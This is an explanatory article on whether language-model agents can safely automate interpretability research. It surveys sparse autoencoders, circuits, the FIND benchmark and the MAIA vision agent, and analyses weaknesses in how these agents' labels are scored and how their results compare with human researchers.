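# Whether AI agents can safely take over interpretability research

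## What interpretability researchers do and what an agent would take over

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the inner workings of a modern AI system by hand. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and the result may translate contracts or classify medical scans without even its developers knowing how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding. It defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

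Skilled people still do most interpretability research, and they do it slowly. Since 2023, several groups have tried handing parts of it to interpretability agents. An interpretability agent is a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), that chooses and runs its own experiments on another model and then writes an explanation.

### What researchers look at

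A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing many units called neurons. For every input, a neuron computes one number, its activation. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier has a high activation for a picture of a dog standing on grass, but an activation near zero when someone replaces the dog with a lion and leaves the grass unchanged. The neuron is probably responding to the dog rather than the grass.

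Few neurons respond to only one concept. The same neuron may respond to both trains and musical instruments, which makes any single label for it wrong. Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, usually spread over many neurons. *You and Your Research Agent*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows a feature from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The feature is active on stretches of the genome that code for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins.

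Features are not marked in the network, so researchers have to extract them, usually with a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For a layer with 1,000 neurons, an SAE might re-describe the 1,000 activations using 20,000 features, of which only a few dozen are active on any one input. In the simplest version, an encoder turns the layer's activations x into feature activations f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds x as x̂ = Df + c. Training lowers the sum of the squared error between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total size of f. The penalty keeps most features at zero.

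The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, and the loss can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced its activations with those rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. An agent could describe every feature in such an SAE perfectly and still miss whatever the SAE failed to capture.

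A circuit is the set of components in a model that together carry out one task. In language models, many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. The standard example is the circuit that the small language model GPT-2 uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) summarises the explanation that Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022, which covers 18 heads in six groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass that information on and steer attention away from "John". A third set, the "name movers", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence. Two heads make the right answer less likely, and the best available guess is that this prevents overconfidence.

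### The steps of the work

Sharkey and colleagues reduce this kind of research to decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. A project on the Mary-and-John sentence runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose a question. How does GPT-2 work out who receives the drink?
2. Locate the relevant components. Researchers disturb one head at a time and keep those whose disturbance changes the answer.
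3. Gather evidence. They record, over many sentences, which words each head attends to and which next words its output favours. For a neuron or a feature they collect top exemplars, the inputs from a dataset that activate it most strongly.
4. Form a hypothesis, for instance that a certain head copies whichever name occurs only once.
5. Test it by intervention, changing something inside the model and watching the output.
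6. Write the explanation.
7. Check it. Can someone who has only the explanation predict what the component will do on new sentences? For a whole circuit, does it behave like the full model, and does it contain everything it needs and nothing it doesn't?
8. Act on it, by editing the model, say, or by holding back its release.

In the fifth step, the researcher tests whether a plausible explanation is correct. Top exemplars show only what tends to accompany a high activation, and they can mislead badly. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same direction in the model's activations very differently depending on which dataset the exemplars came from. Interventions give better evidence about causes. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is", replaces one component's output with its output on "the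 capital of Italy is", and checks whether "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris". In steering, the researcher raises or lowers a feature's activation while the model runs and reads the output.

Much of this work, such as patching every head in turn, recording thousands of activations and writing a short label for each of thousands of features, takes more patience than insight. It also suits a machine unusually well. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most of its experiments need only a model and some computing power, and because an intervention can show whether a claim is true.

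Other steps need judgement, starting with the choice of what to study. Researchers have tended to pick tasks that are simple to define and study, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". Attempts on less convenient tasks have been less successful. Even a sound answer may be worth little if the question was badly chosen. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* warns that it is very easy to fool oneself in research, and that even true insights are not necessarily useful.

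Some steps that look mechanical also require judgement. Running a patch is routine, but the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from a prompt about Italy to one about France reveals the components that carry the difference between the two countries, but nothing about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Researchers also go back and forth between forming hypotheses and testing them. According to Sharkey and colleagues, they rely on intuition and custom experiments to do this, and their papers rarely show the process, only the description they were left with after testing. This is a reason to doubt that a language model will learn the skill by reading. *How I think about my research process*, a guide for new researchers, says that people learn research by doing it, with or without a mentor. Goodfire makes the related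 complaint that training data contains far more examples of good software than of well-run experiments.

Goodfire also reports that its agents were poor at deciding when to accept that an experiment had found nothing and when to distrust a result that looked too good. They leaned towards optimism and sometimes mistook a bug that produced 100% accuracy for a discovery. These are one company's impressions from work with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and Goodfire expected many of the faults to fade as models improved. Even so, an agent that ran every experiment flawlessly but could not tell a breakthrough from a bug would leave researchers with the hardest part of their work.

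### Three degrees of automation

Researchers began automating this work well before agents, and the least autonomous form of automation is a fixed procedure that locates components. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the model as a graph of components and connections. It removes the connections that make little difference to the task and returns the rest. No language model runs the procedure, and nobody has to interpret anything along the way. Because the output doesn't explain what the remaining parts do, ACDC and its successors speed up the second step but leave the later ones to people.

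In one-shot labelling, a model receives a fixed set of evidence about a component, usually its top exemplars, and writes a description without running any further experiments. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, did this for neurons in vision models. It was a specialised system that learned from human examples, and the accompanying dataset contained about 60,000 human annotations of neurons from seven models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a general language model instead. They prompted it with text that activated a neuron, asked what the neuron responded to, and scored the answer by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text.

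Both systems are now obsolete, but their method is still widely used and still has the same faults. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual check of 50 one-shot labels for features in Gemma 2, a Google language model, in which 38% failed. Some were too broad, too narrow, false or unreadable. Others described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. That last error is hard to avoid with exemplars alone, because they show a component's inputs but not its effects. The sample was small, and the investigators judged the labels themselves.

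An interpretability agent can gather more evidence after forming a first explanation. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built an early one and tested it on functions with known answers. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, show how the extra evidence can improve a label. A one-shot label tied one Gemma 2 feature to "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Their agent wrote 12 prompts that should activate the feature if a hypothesis were right and 12 matched prompts that should not, ran them, and revised the hypothesis where it failed. The revised labels all mentioned that the text was informal French, which the first label had missed.

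Haklay and colleagues built a system on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs such a loop to explain the parts of known circuits. Say the agent is studying one head in the Mary-and-John circuit. It starts each turn by reading the results of its previous experiments. It then writes down three to five hypotheses that would fit them, one of which might be that the head finds the recipient of a gift. Last, it requests new experiments and gives a reason for each. In one case, the agent said it wanted to test whether a head's behaviour "is specific to giving actions or works with other verb types", so it wrote the new sentence "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". A separate program runs the experiment and returns the numbers. If the head still favours "Michael", the hypothesis about gifts is too narrow, because nobody in the sentence is giving anything. If the head has no effect, the hypothesis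 carries over to the next turn. The loop stops when the agent submits a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments.

This looks much like what a researcher does, and MAIA, an agent for vision models, works the same way with generated and edited pictures. But people made several of the important decisions before the loop began. Haklay and colleagues chose the task and supplied the list of heads. They also required the agent to run patching experiments and to try sentences outside the original set, and they told it how to interpret a rise or fall in a word's probability. The agent took over steps three to six. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system also extends to the second step, since a user can ask for features related to Spanish, for example, without knowing where in the model to look.

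### What taking over would mean

Whether agents can safely take over this research involves two questions. The first is whether an agent's explanations are as good as a researcher's. This can be measured, though the human standard is lower than one might expect. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and list several convincing explanations that later proved false.

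The other question is what happens if people rely on an agent's explanations when they are wrong. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a hypothetical family doctor who feels that an AI system's diagnosis is wrong and asks the system to explain it. A false but fluent answer could lead the doctor to drop a justified doubt. By contrast, a wrong label on a feature that nobody uses does no harm. The harm depends on how people use an explanation as much as on the error rate, so knowing how good an agent's work is does not settle whether it is safe to rely on. Even an agent that matches the experts may be dangerous if everyone stops checking its work because it has done well, while a mediocre one may be harmless if a researcher tests each of its suggestions.

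For the same reason, "take over" has to cover a range of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent suggests hypotheses and a researcher does the rest. At the next, the agent runs experiments while a researcher watches and redirects it, which is how Goodfire first used its own agent. The agent can also work unsupervised and give a person a finished explanation to review. Goodfire also uses its agent this way and finds that human checking has become the main bottleneck, which gives any busy team a reason to check less. With more autonomy, people use the agent's explanations without reading them first. At the highest level, the agent acts on its own findings, for example by clearing a model for release, and nobody reviews the decision.

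The people who build these agents have so far wanted humans to keep overseeing AI systems. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) write in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight of AI systems". Gordon (2024) reports in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* that the same MIT group's long-term hope is for nearly autonomous agents that audit other systems while human scientists oversee and guide them.

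## Inferring what an unknown function does

The simplest test of an interpretability agent uses a function written by a researcher instead of a real network. The agent can't see the definition and has to work out what the function does by calling it on inputs of its choice. FIND, the benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023, contains 2,275 of these functions. Because the researchers know every definition, they can mark the agent's answer right or wrong, which nobody can do for an ordinary neuron. Later tests on vision neurons and on circuits use the same idea.

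An agent that does well on FIND can handle the middle part of interpretability research, from gathering evidence to writing the explanation. But the agent never looks inside the function, whereas a researcher studying a real network can usually look inside it. Schwettmann and colleagues consider the skills FIND tests necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

### The functions

The 1,000 numeric functions include straight lines, square roots and sine waves, each with a random scale and offset. About 15% have added noise, 15% combine two simpler functions, and 15% are small neural networks trained to approximate a function. Another 15% are "corrupted", meaning that over part of the range the function returns values close to its own average instead of its usual output.

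Another 1,000 functions change strings of letters, for instance by reversing them or replacing one letter with another. Most chain two or more operations. One function replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa".

The remaining 275 functions are closer to what researchers find in language models. Of these, 200 imitate neurons. They take a word and return a number between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the word is associated with a hidden concept such as road transport. Sixty of them respond to two unrelated concepts, as many real neurons do. The other 75 functions take one item and return a related one, such as a country's capital. Fifty of these have a built-in exception. For example, one might return "undefined" for every country in South America.

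The concept and relation functions run on a language model, Vicuna-13B. A concept function prompts Vicuna to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't, then outputs p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna assigns to the two answers. This makes the "known" definitions a little unreliable. The average output was 0.85 for words that people had listed for a concept and 0.08 for words listed for other concepts. For hiking, however, the average for listed words was only 0.38, so an agent that failed to name hiking may have described the outputs it saw quite accurately.

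### The scoring rules

For a numeric function, the agent submits Python code. If f is the true function and g is the agent's code, the error is

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

with both averages taken over inputs from −128 to 128. An error below 0.1 counts as a success. For strings, the agent's code has to produce exactly the right output on test strings, ten for each function.

Schwettmann and colleagues trained a copy of Vicuna-13B to judge the agent's written descriptions of functions. The judge reads a description and picks which of three examples fits it. For a function from countries to capitals, the examples might be "Germany → Berlin", "Germany → Europe" and "ruby → red". The judge does this ten times per function. An agent that has learned nothing should still score about one third, because the judge can only guess from a worthless description.

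The judge seems sound. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time, although its training included descriptions of the same functions. Paid workers did the same task for a sample of concept and relation functions, and their scores for GPT-4's descriptions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the judge's.

The weakness is that the wrong options come from other functions chosen at random, so a vague description is often enough to rule them out. Suppose an agent says that the "flppa" function reverses words. That is only half of what the function does, and the agent's code would fail on every test string, but the judge would probably still prefer "apple → flppa" to "apple → BPPLE".

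### What GPT-4 achieved in 2023

The strongest agent ran on GPT-4. Schwettmann and colleagues also tested one-shot labelling, giving GPT-4 the function's outputs for ten fixed inputs. In a third condition, the agent started from those ten inputs and then ran its own experiments.

| Functions and scoring | Score from guessing | Agent alone | One-shot labelling | Agent with starting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
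| Numeric, by code | 0 | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Strings, by code | 0 | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Strings, by description | 0.33 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Concepts, by description | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations, by description | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The scores of 0.23 and 0.82 on the same string functions differ mostly because one scoring method is stricter. The 0.56 score for the agent's concept descriptions can include correct guesses by the judge. If a good description always leads the judge to the right example and a bad one leaves it guessing, only about a third of the descriptions were good.

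Other models did worse. Llama-2 scored close to the guessing rate on concepts and often made up outputs instead of calling the function. Given a function that responded to journalism, it reported 0.8 for "dog" and 0.4 for "tree" without testing either word, and concluded that the function responded to physical objects.

Schwettmann and colleagues write that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, but they don't explain how they calculated this. Weighting the unaided GPT-4 scores by the number of functions gives a failure rate of 68% if the string functions are scored by code, or 42% if they are scored by description. By any of these figures, the 2023 models could not do even this simplified work reliably.

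### Why ten fixed words beat free experiments

An agent that could try any word scored far lower on concepts than the same model did when given ten words it hadn't chosen.

GPT-4 had trouble because of the words it tried. Language models tend to begin with everyday words, such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which works well when the function responds to road transport. GPT-4's first six words happened to include "car", which returned 0.98, while the other five returned almost nothing. It then tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost zero), and correctly concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles. But some functions respond to The New York Times, or to arachnids. For these, everyday words all return numbers near zero, which gives little hint of what to try next. GPT-4 also gave up early, averaging about four rounds of queries before writing its answer.

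Giving GPT-4 ten starting words, two of which belonged to the hidden concept, raised its score on concepts from 0.56 to 0.89. Further experiments did not improve that score, but they raised the score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92. They may have helped there because one example can fit several relations. "Japan → Tokyo" fits both "capital" and "largest city", and a query about Australia would show which is correct.

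When given starting examples, the GPT-4 agent matched or beat one-shot labelling, but without them it did slightly better on relations and much worse on concepts. These results qualify the claim in Schwettmann and colleagues' introduction that agents outperform methods that don't run experiments.

The starting words were a strong hint, because people wrote the lists knowing the answer. Nobody has such a list for a real neuron, but its top exemplars (the inputs that activate it most) serve the same purpose. An agent working on a real network therefore has no reason to start from "apple" and "dog".

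Starting examples can also mislead. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 language models three words and asked them to find the hidden category by testing further words. The three words always came from a narrower category than the right one. In one game they were a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate), and the answer was "animals". A model that guesses "vertebrates" and tests only more vertebrates will get "yes" every time and never find out that its guess is too narrow. It has to test something it expects to fail, such as a beetle.

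Models that did this won more often. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the categories and used only 27% of its tests to confirm its current guess. The models without extended reasoning mostly sought confirmation, and the best of them found 41%. A neuron's top exemplars carry the same risk because they may cover only part of what it responds to.

### Missed exceptions

The agent almost never found the exceptions built into the relation functions, even though its prompt included a warning that they might exist and an instruction to report them. It gave "country to capital, except in South America" much the same description as "country to capital".

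The likely cause is again too little searching, as Tamar Rott Shaham, who co-led the work, told Gordon. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries. An agent that tried ten countries at random would miss all 12 about half the time. It would need to try about 35 for a 90% chance of finding one, which a program can do easily, though a person would find it tedious.

An agent that fails in this way can still score 0.8, because only two of the judge's ten questions concern the exception. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on relations with an exception than on those without. Its score of 0.92 therefore doesn't show that it can find rare misbehaviour, which may be what someone inspecting a real model is looking for. For example, a network that treats one group of inputs differently because of biased training data would look much like one of these functions.

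### A wrong answer that passes

In one published example, the hidden function is

f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The function stays at about 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and stays at about 0.7 after that. GPT-4 began sensibly by testing the ends of the range, where it found 9.7 on the left and 0.7 on the right. It then tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to find where the change happened. The results included f(5) = 8.05 and f(6) = 3.81, which put the drop in the right place.

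GPT-4 then misread its own data. It wrote that the function falls for inputs between −6 and 0, with some noise, and equals 0.7 for any higher input. There was no noise, and its first batch of tests had shown that f(0) was almost exactly 9.7. More searching would not have helped, but running its code on the data it already had would have exposed the mistake. The prompt, however, allowed it only to call the hidden function.

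The answer still passes. The agent's code returns 9.7 for x up to −6, 9.7 − 9((x + 6)/6)² from −6 to 0, and 0.7 above 0. The squared gap between this and the true function adds up to about 97 between −6 and 0, and about 424 above 0, where the true function stays high for almost six more units. The square of the true function adds up to about 12,600 over the whole range, so the error is (97 + 424)/12,600, or about 0.041, well under the limit of 0.1.

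A much worse answer, one that put the drop 15 units from its true position, would also pass. This is because the formula divides by the average of f², which is large for any function that sits far from zero. Dividing instead by the variance of f, which measures how much the function changes, would give 0.101 and a narrow fail. Similarly, if the function were a sine wave that swings between 25 and 35, which is within the range of scales and offsets FIND uses, an agent that answered "always 30" would miss the oscillation entirely but score an error of 0.014.

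An agent can also be scored as successful when it misses a corrupted stretch. If f(x) is |x| except on a stretch of 20 units where it returns its average, an agent that answers |x| and misses the stretch gets an error below 0.05. Some of the agent's successes on numeric functions may therefore be wrong in ways that would matter to a researcher, and the score of 0.33 is probably too high.

### How people would do

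Nobody knows how well people would do on FIND. Schwettmann and colleagues had people write the lists of related words and judge some of the descriptions, but never asked anyone to work out a function, so their results can't show whether GPT-4 was better or worse at this than a researcher would be.

Psychologists have studied people on a simpler version of the task. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment, which Peter Wason published in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them test other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 had found it by the end. Those six had run nearly two tests that contradicted their current guess for each one that agreed with it. The others had run about one contradicting test for every four that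 agreed.

The experiment is a poor benchmark for interpretability researchers because it tested only 29 people on one rule, and researchers are trained to doubt their first idea. It still gives reason not to assume that a person would have scored close to 100% on FIND.

### Newer models on similar tests

GPT-4's scores are out of date, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of FIND with models from 2025 or 2026. Similar tests give a rough idea of what has changed.

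The closest match to FIND's coding tasks is *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which models reconstruct 1,114 hidden Python functions by calling them. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7%. These are ordinary programs, some of them from programming competitions, so the figure isn't comparable to GPT-4's 0.23 on strings. The models could also submit a program and, if it was wrong, receive an input on which it failed. No interpretability agent gets this help with a real neuron.

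*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on a wider range of hidden systems, including ciphers, circuits of logic gates and colliding balls. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, scoring above 70% on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard ones. All 19 models had trouble planning their experiments and adapting them to what they had found, much as GPT-4 did on FIND. Both o3 and o3-mini are now old, and newer models may well do better.

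Better instructions can help. Jhaveri and colleagues asked language models to find number rules like Wason's, and told them either to look for a rule and its opposite at the same time or to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect. The average success rate rose from 42% to 56% among models that reason at length before answering. The other models gained little from the second instruction, and most did worse with the first.

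Another remedy is to have ordinary code choose the experiments instead of the model. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, have a language model propose many candidate programs and discard any that contradict the data. Code then picks the next input by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the right program. Suppose four equally likely candidates remain. An input for which all four give the same output has an expected gain of zero, while one for which two give one output and two give another has a gain of one bit, because either answer rules out half of the candidates.

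Chan and Cotterell tested this on CodeARC's functions with six small open models. For five of them, it was more accurate than letting the model choose its own inputs. Olmo3-7B's accuracy rose from 11% to 33%, while Ministral-8B's fell. Much of the gain probably came from keeping several candidate programs instead of committing to one, since accuracy was about the same when inputs were picked at random and the rest of the procedure was unchanged, though this took more queries. The procedure often stopped early on a wrong program, because the candidates the models rated most likely were right far less often than the models' confidence implied.

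## Labelling neurons in vision models

A real neuron has no written definition, so an agent's label for it is harder to grade than an answer on FIND. MAIA, which the same MIT group built in 2024, labels neurons in image models. It can also look for biases in a whole classifier, but Rott Shaham and colleagues tested it mainly on single neurons. They compared its labels with those of eight interpretability researchers.

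MAIA's labels roughly matched the researchers' on one of three models. After correcting an apparent error in the published averages, the researchers' labels were better on the other two. The MAIA paper's abstract is more favourable, calling MAIA's labels "comparable" to the researchers'. In 2025 another group found that two cheaper methods, neither of which runs experiments, described neurons more accurately than MAIA.

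### How MAIA works

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The prompt describes a small library of Python functions and sets a task, such as describing unit 122 in layer 4 of an image classifier. GPT-4V writes a short program that calls some of these functions. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the images and activations, which GPT-4V uses to write the next program. The run ends when GPT-4V submits a description and a short label.

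The library gives MAIA five main tools.

- One function finds top exemplars. It returns 15 of them from the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of photographs, and darkens the parts of each image that the neuron did not respond to. MAIA often starts here.
- An image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, draws whatever MAIA describes.
- An image editor, InstructPix2Pix, changes one thing in a picture, for instance by replacing a dog with a lion.
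- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments, describes the highlighted parts of an image or says what several images have in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.
- A log stores the results that MAIA will need later. MAIA can't go back to a result it did not log.

MILAN, a one-shot labeller from 2022, uses only a neuron's top exemplars, the images that activate it most strongly. MAIA can also test how the neuron responds to altered images. In the published examples, it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and it added antelope horns to a horse.

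### One neuron from first guess to label

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built artificial neurons for testing. One responds to dogs, but only if the picture also contains a leash. This rule is simple enough to work out what each experiment should return. The run below is an illustration based on that rule, not a transcript.

1. MAIA asks for the top exemplars and gets 15 photographs of dogs on leashes. The dog is bright in each one and the leash is dark, because the neuron highlights only the dog. The obvious hypothesis is "dogs".
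2. To test this, MAIA generates a dog on a leash in a park, a dog asleep on a sofa and a cat on a leash. Only the first picture activates the neuron, so neither "dogs" nor "leashes" can be the whole answer.
3. MAIA asks the editor to replace the leash in the first picture with a scarf. The activation falls to zero, although the dog is still there.
4. It asks the fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the pictures, in case it has missed something else that they share, and logs the results.
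5. It submits the label "dogs on leashes".

An agent that stopped after the first step would probably have answered "dogs". The third step is useful only if the editor, InstructPix2Pix, changes the leash without changing the dog, which it did not always do. MAIA is instructed to phrase edits as replacements because the editor was worse at removing things.

### How to score a label without an answer key

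For real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether each label could predict the neuron's behaviour on new pictures. They took 100 neurons each from ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. MAIA and MILAN each labelled every neuron, and the researchers labelled a quarter of them.

GPT-4 read each label and wrote seven prompts for pictures that should excite the neuron and seven for neutral pictures. For the label "intricate masks", the first seven might include a Venetian mask and the other seven a red bus. A neuron with three labels had 42 prompts. For each label, a second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The experimenters generated the pictures and measured the neuron's mean activation on each set. If the label is good, the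 mean should be high for the first set and low for the second.

This method tends to overrate weak labels because all three labels share one pool of prompts. Suppose a neuron responds to masks and MILAN labels it "faces". GPT-4 may match "faces" with a prompt about a Venetian mask that it wrote for MAIA's label, which would raise the score of MILAN's less accurate label. The method may also slightly favour MAIA over the researchers, because GPT-4 interprets the labels and a version of GPT-4 wrote MAIA's.

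### MAIA against eight researchers

The eight researchers, who all knew Python, received MAIA's prompt and tools and wrote their own programs in a notebook. They typically needed about seven rounds of experiments per neuron, though a hard neuron could take up to 39.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the mean activation on pictures that should excite the neuron, and the second is the mean on neutral pictures.

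| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |
| DINO, as printed in the preprint | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 1.97 / −0.23 |
| DINO, recomputed from its layers | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |

The last row is there because three of the printed DINO averages don't follow from the results for individual layers. Weighting each layer by its number of neurons reproduces all the other averages except the researchers' 4.15 on ResNet-152, which comes out as 4.03, too small a difference to matter. On DINO, the researchers' 1.97 becomes 2.75. The printed pair for the researchers (1.97 and −0.23) is almost identical to a pair the preprint gives elsewhere for MAIA on DINO (1.98 and −0.23), so someone may have copied the wrong figures.

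In the printed results, MAIA and the researchers excite DINO's neurons about equally well. After the correction, the gap between exciting and neutral pictures is 3.30 for the researchers, 2.15 for MAIA and 1.35 for MILAN.

Early layers in a vision network tend to detect simple patterns such as edges, while later layers respond to more complex things such as objects.

| Layer | MAIA | Researchers |
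|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, block 3 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| DINO, layer 7 | 1.67 / 0.82 | 2.58 / 0.54 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 8.64 / −1.06 |
| DINO, layer 11 | −1.41 / −1.84 | −0.61 / −2.49 |
| CLIP, block 2 | 2.78 / 2.39 | 2.22 / 2.81 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

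The researchers outscored MAIA most clearly in block 3 of ResNet-152 and in DINO's later layers. In block 3, MAIA and MILAN both scored 1.28, while the researchers scored twice that. MAIA and the researchers were level on CLIP's last block.

In the first two blocks of ResNet-152 and of CLIP, the labels were of little use. Pictures meant to match the researchers' labels activated the neurons less than neutral pictures did. One possible reason is that almost every picture contains edges and textures, so it is hard to write prompts that produce one picture with the right pattern and another without it. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the layer before ResNet-152's first block, pictures meant to match the labels activated the neurons about twice as much as neutral pictures did, for all three sets of labels. In the blocks where the labels failed, the test is probably a poor measure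 of who understood the neurons better.

MAIA's advantage over MILAN also comes mostly from late layers. The last block accounts for almost all of it on ResNet-152 and nearly nine-tenths on CLIP. This is partly because neurons in the last block have much higher activations and so dominate the average. But MAIA and MILAN also score nearly the same in each of ResNet-152's other blocks.

The comparison is small, with researchers labelling about 25 neurons per model and only about six in DINO's layer 9. One neuron with unusually high activations could create much of the difference in that layer. MAIA's averages cover all 100 neurons, including about 75 that no researcher saw. Each neuron had only one human label, so nobody knows how much two researchers would have disagreed.

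The setup also held the researchers back. They had to use MAIA's image generator and editor despite the tools' faults, whereas a researcher working normally could choose other methods or spend a day on a puzzling neuron. The results therefore suggest that experts beat the 2024 agent on later layers even when using its tools, but the sample is too small to estimate the margin precisely.

### Artificial neurons with known answers

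Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons like the one for dogs on leashes, so that they would know the correct label for each. In each neuron, a detector finds whatever a written phrase describes, and a second model outlines it. The detector's confidence is the neuron's activation. About half of the neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains, or to one concept only when another is present.

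Online workers saw the true concept and two competing descriptions, and picked the description that matched it better. Ten workers judged each pair.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA against researchers | 0.53 |
| Researchers against MILAN | 0.83 |

MAIA was clearly better than MILAN here, but its score of 0.53 against the researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers labelled a quarter of the neurons, or about 21, and ten workers judged each one, which gives roughly 210 choices. Even if every choice were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.60. The true interval is wider, because workers comparing the same two descriptions will often agree for the same reason. Rott Shaham and colleagues report a margin of only 0.001, which is far too narrow for this sample.

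The three results also fit together poorly. The researchers beat MILAN 83% of the time, which is odds of about 4.9 to 1, and MAIA's odds of beating it were about 2.7 to 1. If workers judged quality on a consistent scale, the researchers should have beaten MAIA about 64% of the time, but they did so only 47% of the time. This may be because the comparison between MAIA and MILAN could draw on all 85 neurons, while those involving the researchers covered only the researchers' quarter of them. Chance could also explain the gap, since the sample is compatible with MAIA being a little better than the researchers, equal to them or somewhat worse.

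Artificial neurons are also easier to describe than many real ones, because their concepts have to be simple enough for the detector to recognise. The detector can't imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres.

### What the tools contribute

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran MAIA with some of its tools removed or replaced. It did worse on average with only top exemplars or only generated pictures. They found it worked best when it started from exemplars and then ran further tests with generated pictures, much as GPT-4 benefited from starting examples on FIND.

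They then replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better image generator. The table gives the results for the neurons the researchers had labelled, again with exciting pictures before neutral ones.

| Model | Top exemplars only | With Stable Diffusion | With DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
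| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

On ResNet-152, Stable Diffusion barely raised activation on exciting pictures, but DALL-E 3 raised it a lot. DINO showed no such gain. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that MAIA's tools may have limited it more than its skill in using them did. If so, an agent with today's image models should do better, though perhaps not on every network, given the DINO result.

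### Where MAIA went wrong

MAIA sometimes chose a wrong label because an image model had produced the wrong picture. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with changes specified by position relative to another object. Stable Diffusion sometimes applied a property to the wrong part of the scene. If MAIA prompts for a red hat on a brown dog and gets a red dog, a high activation is not reliable evidence about hats.

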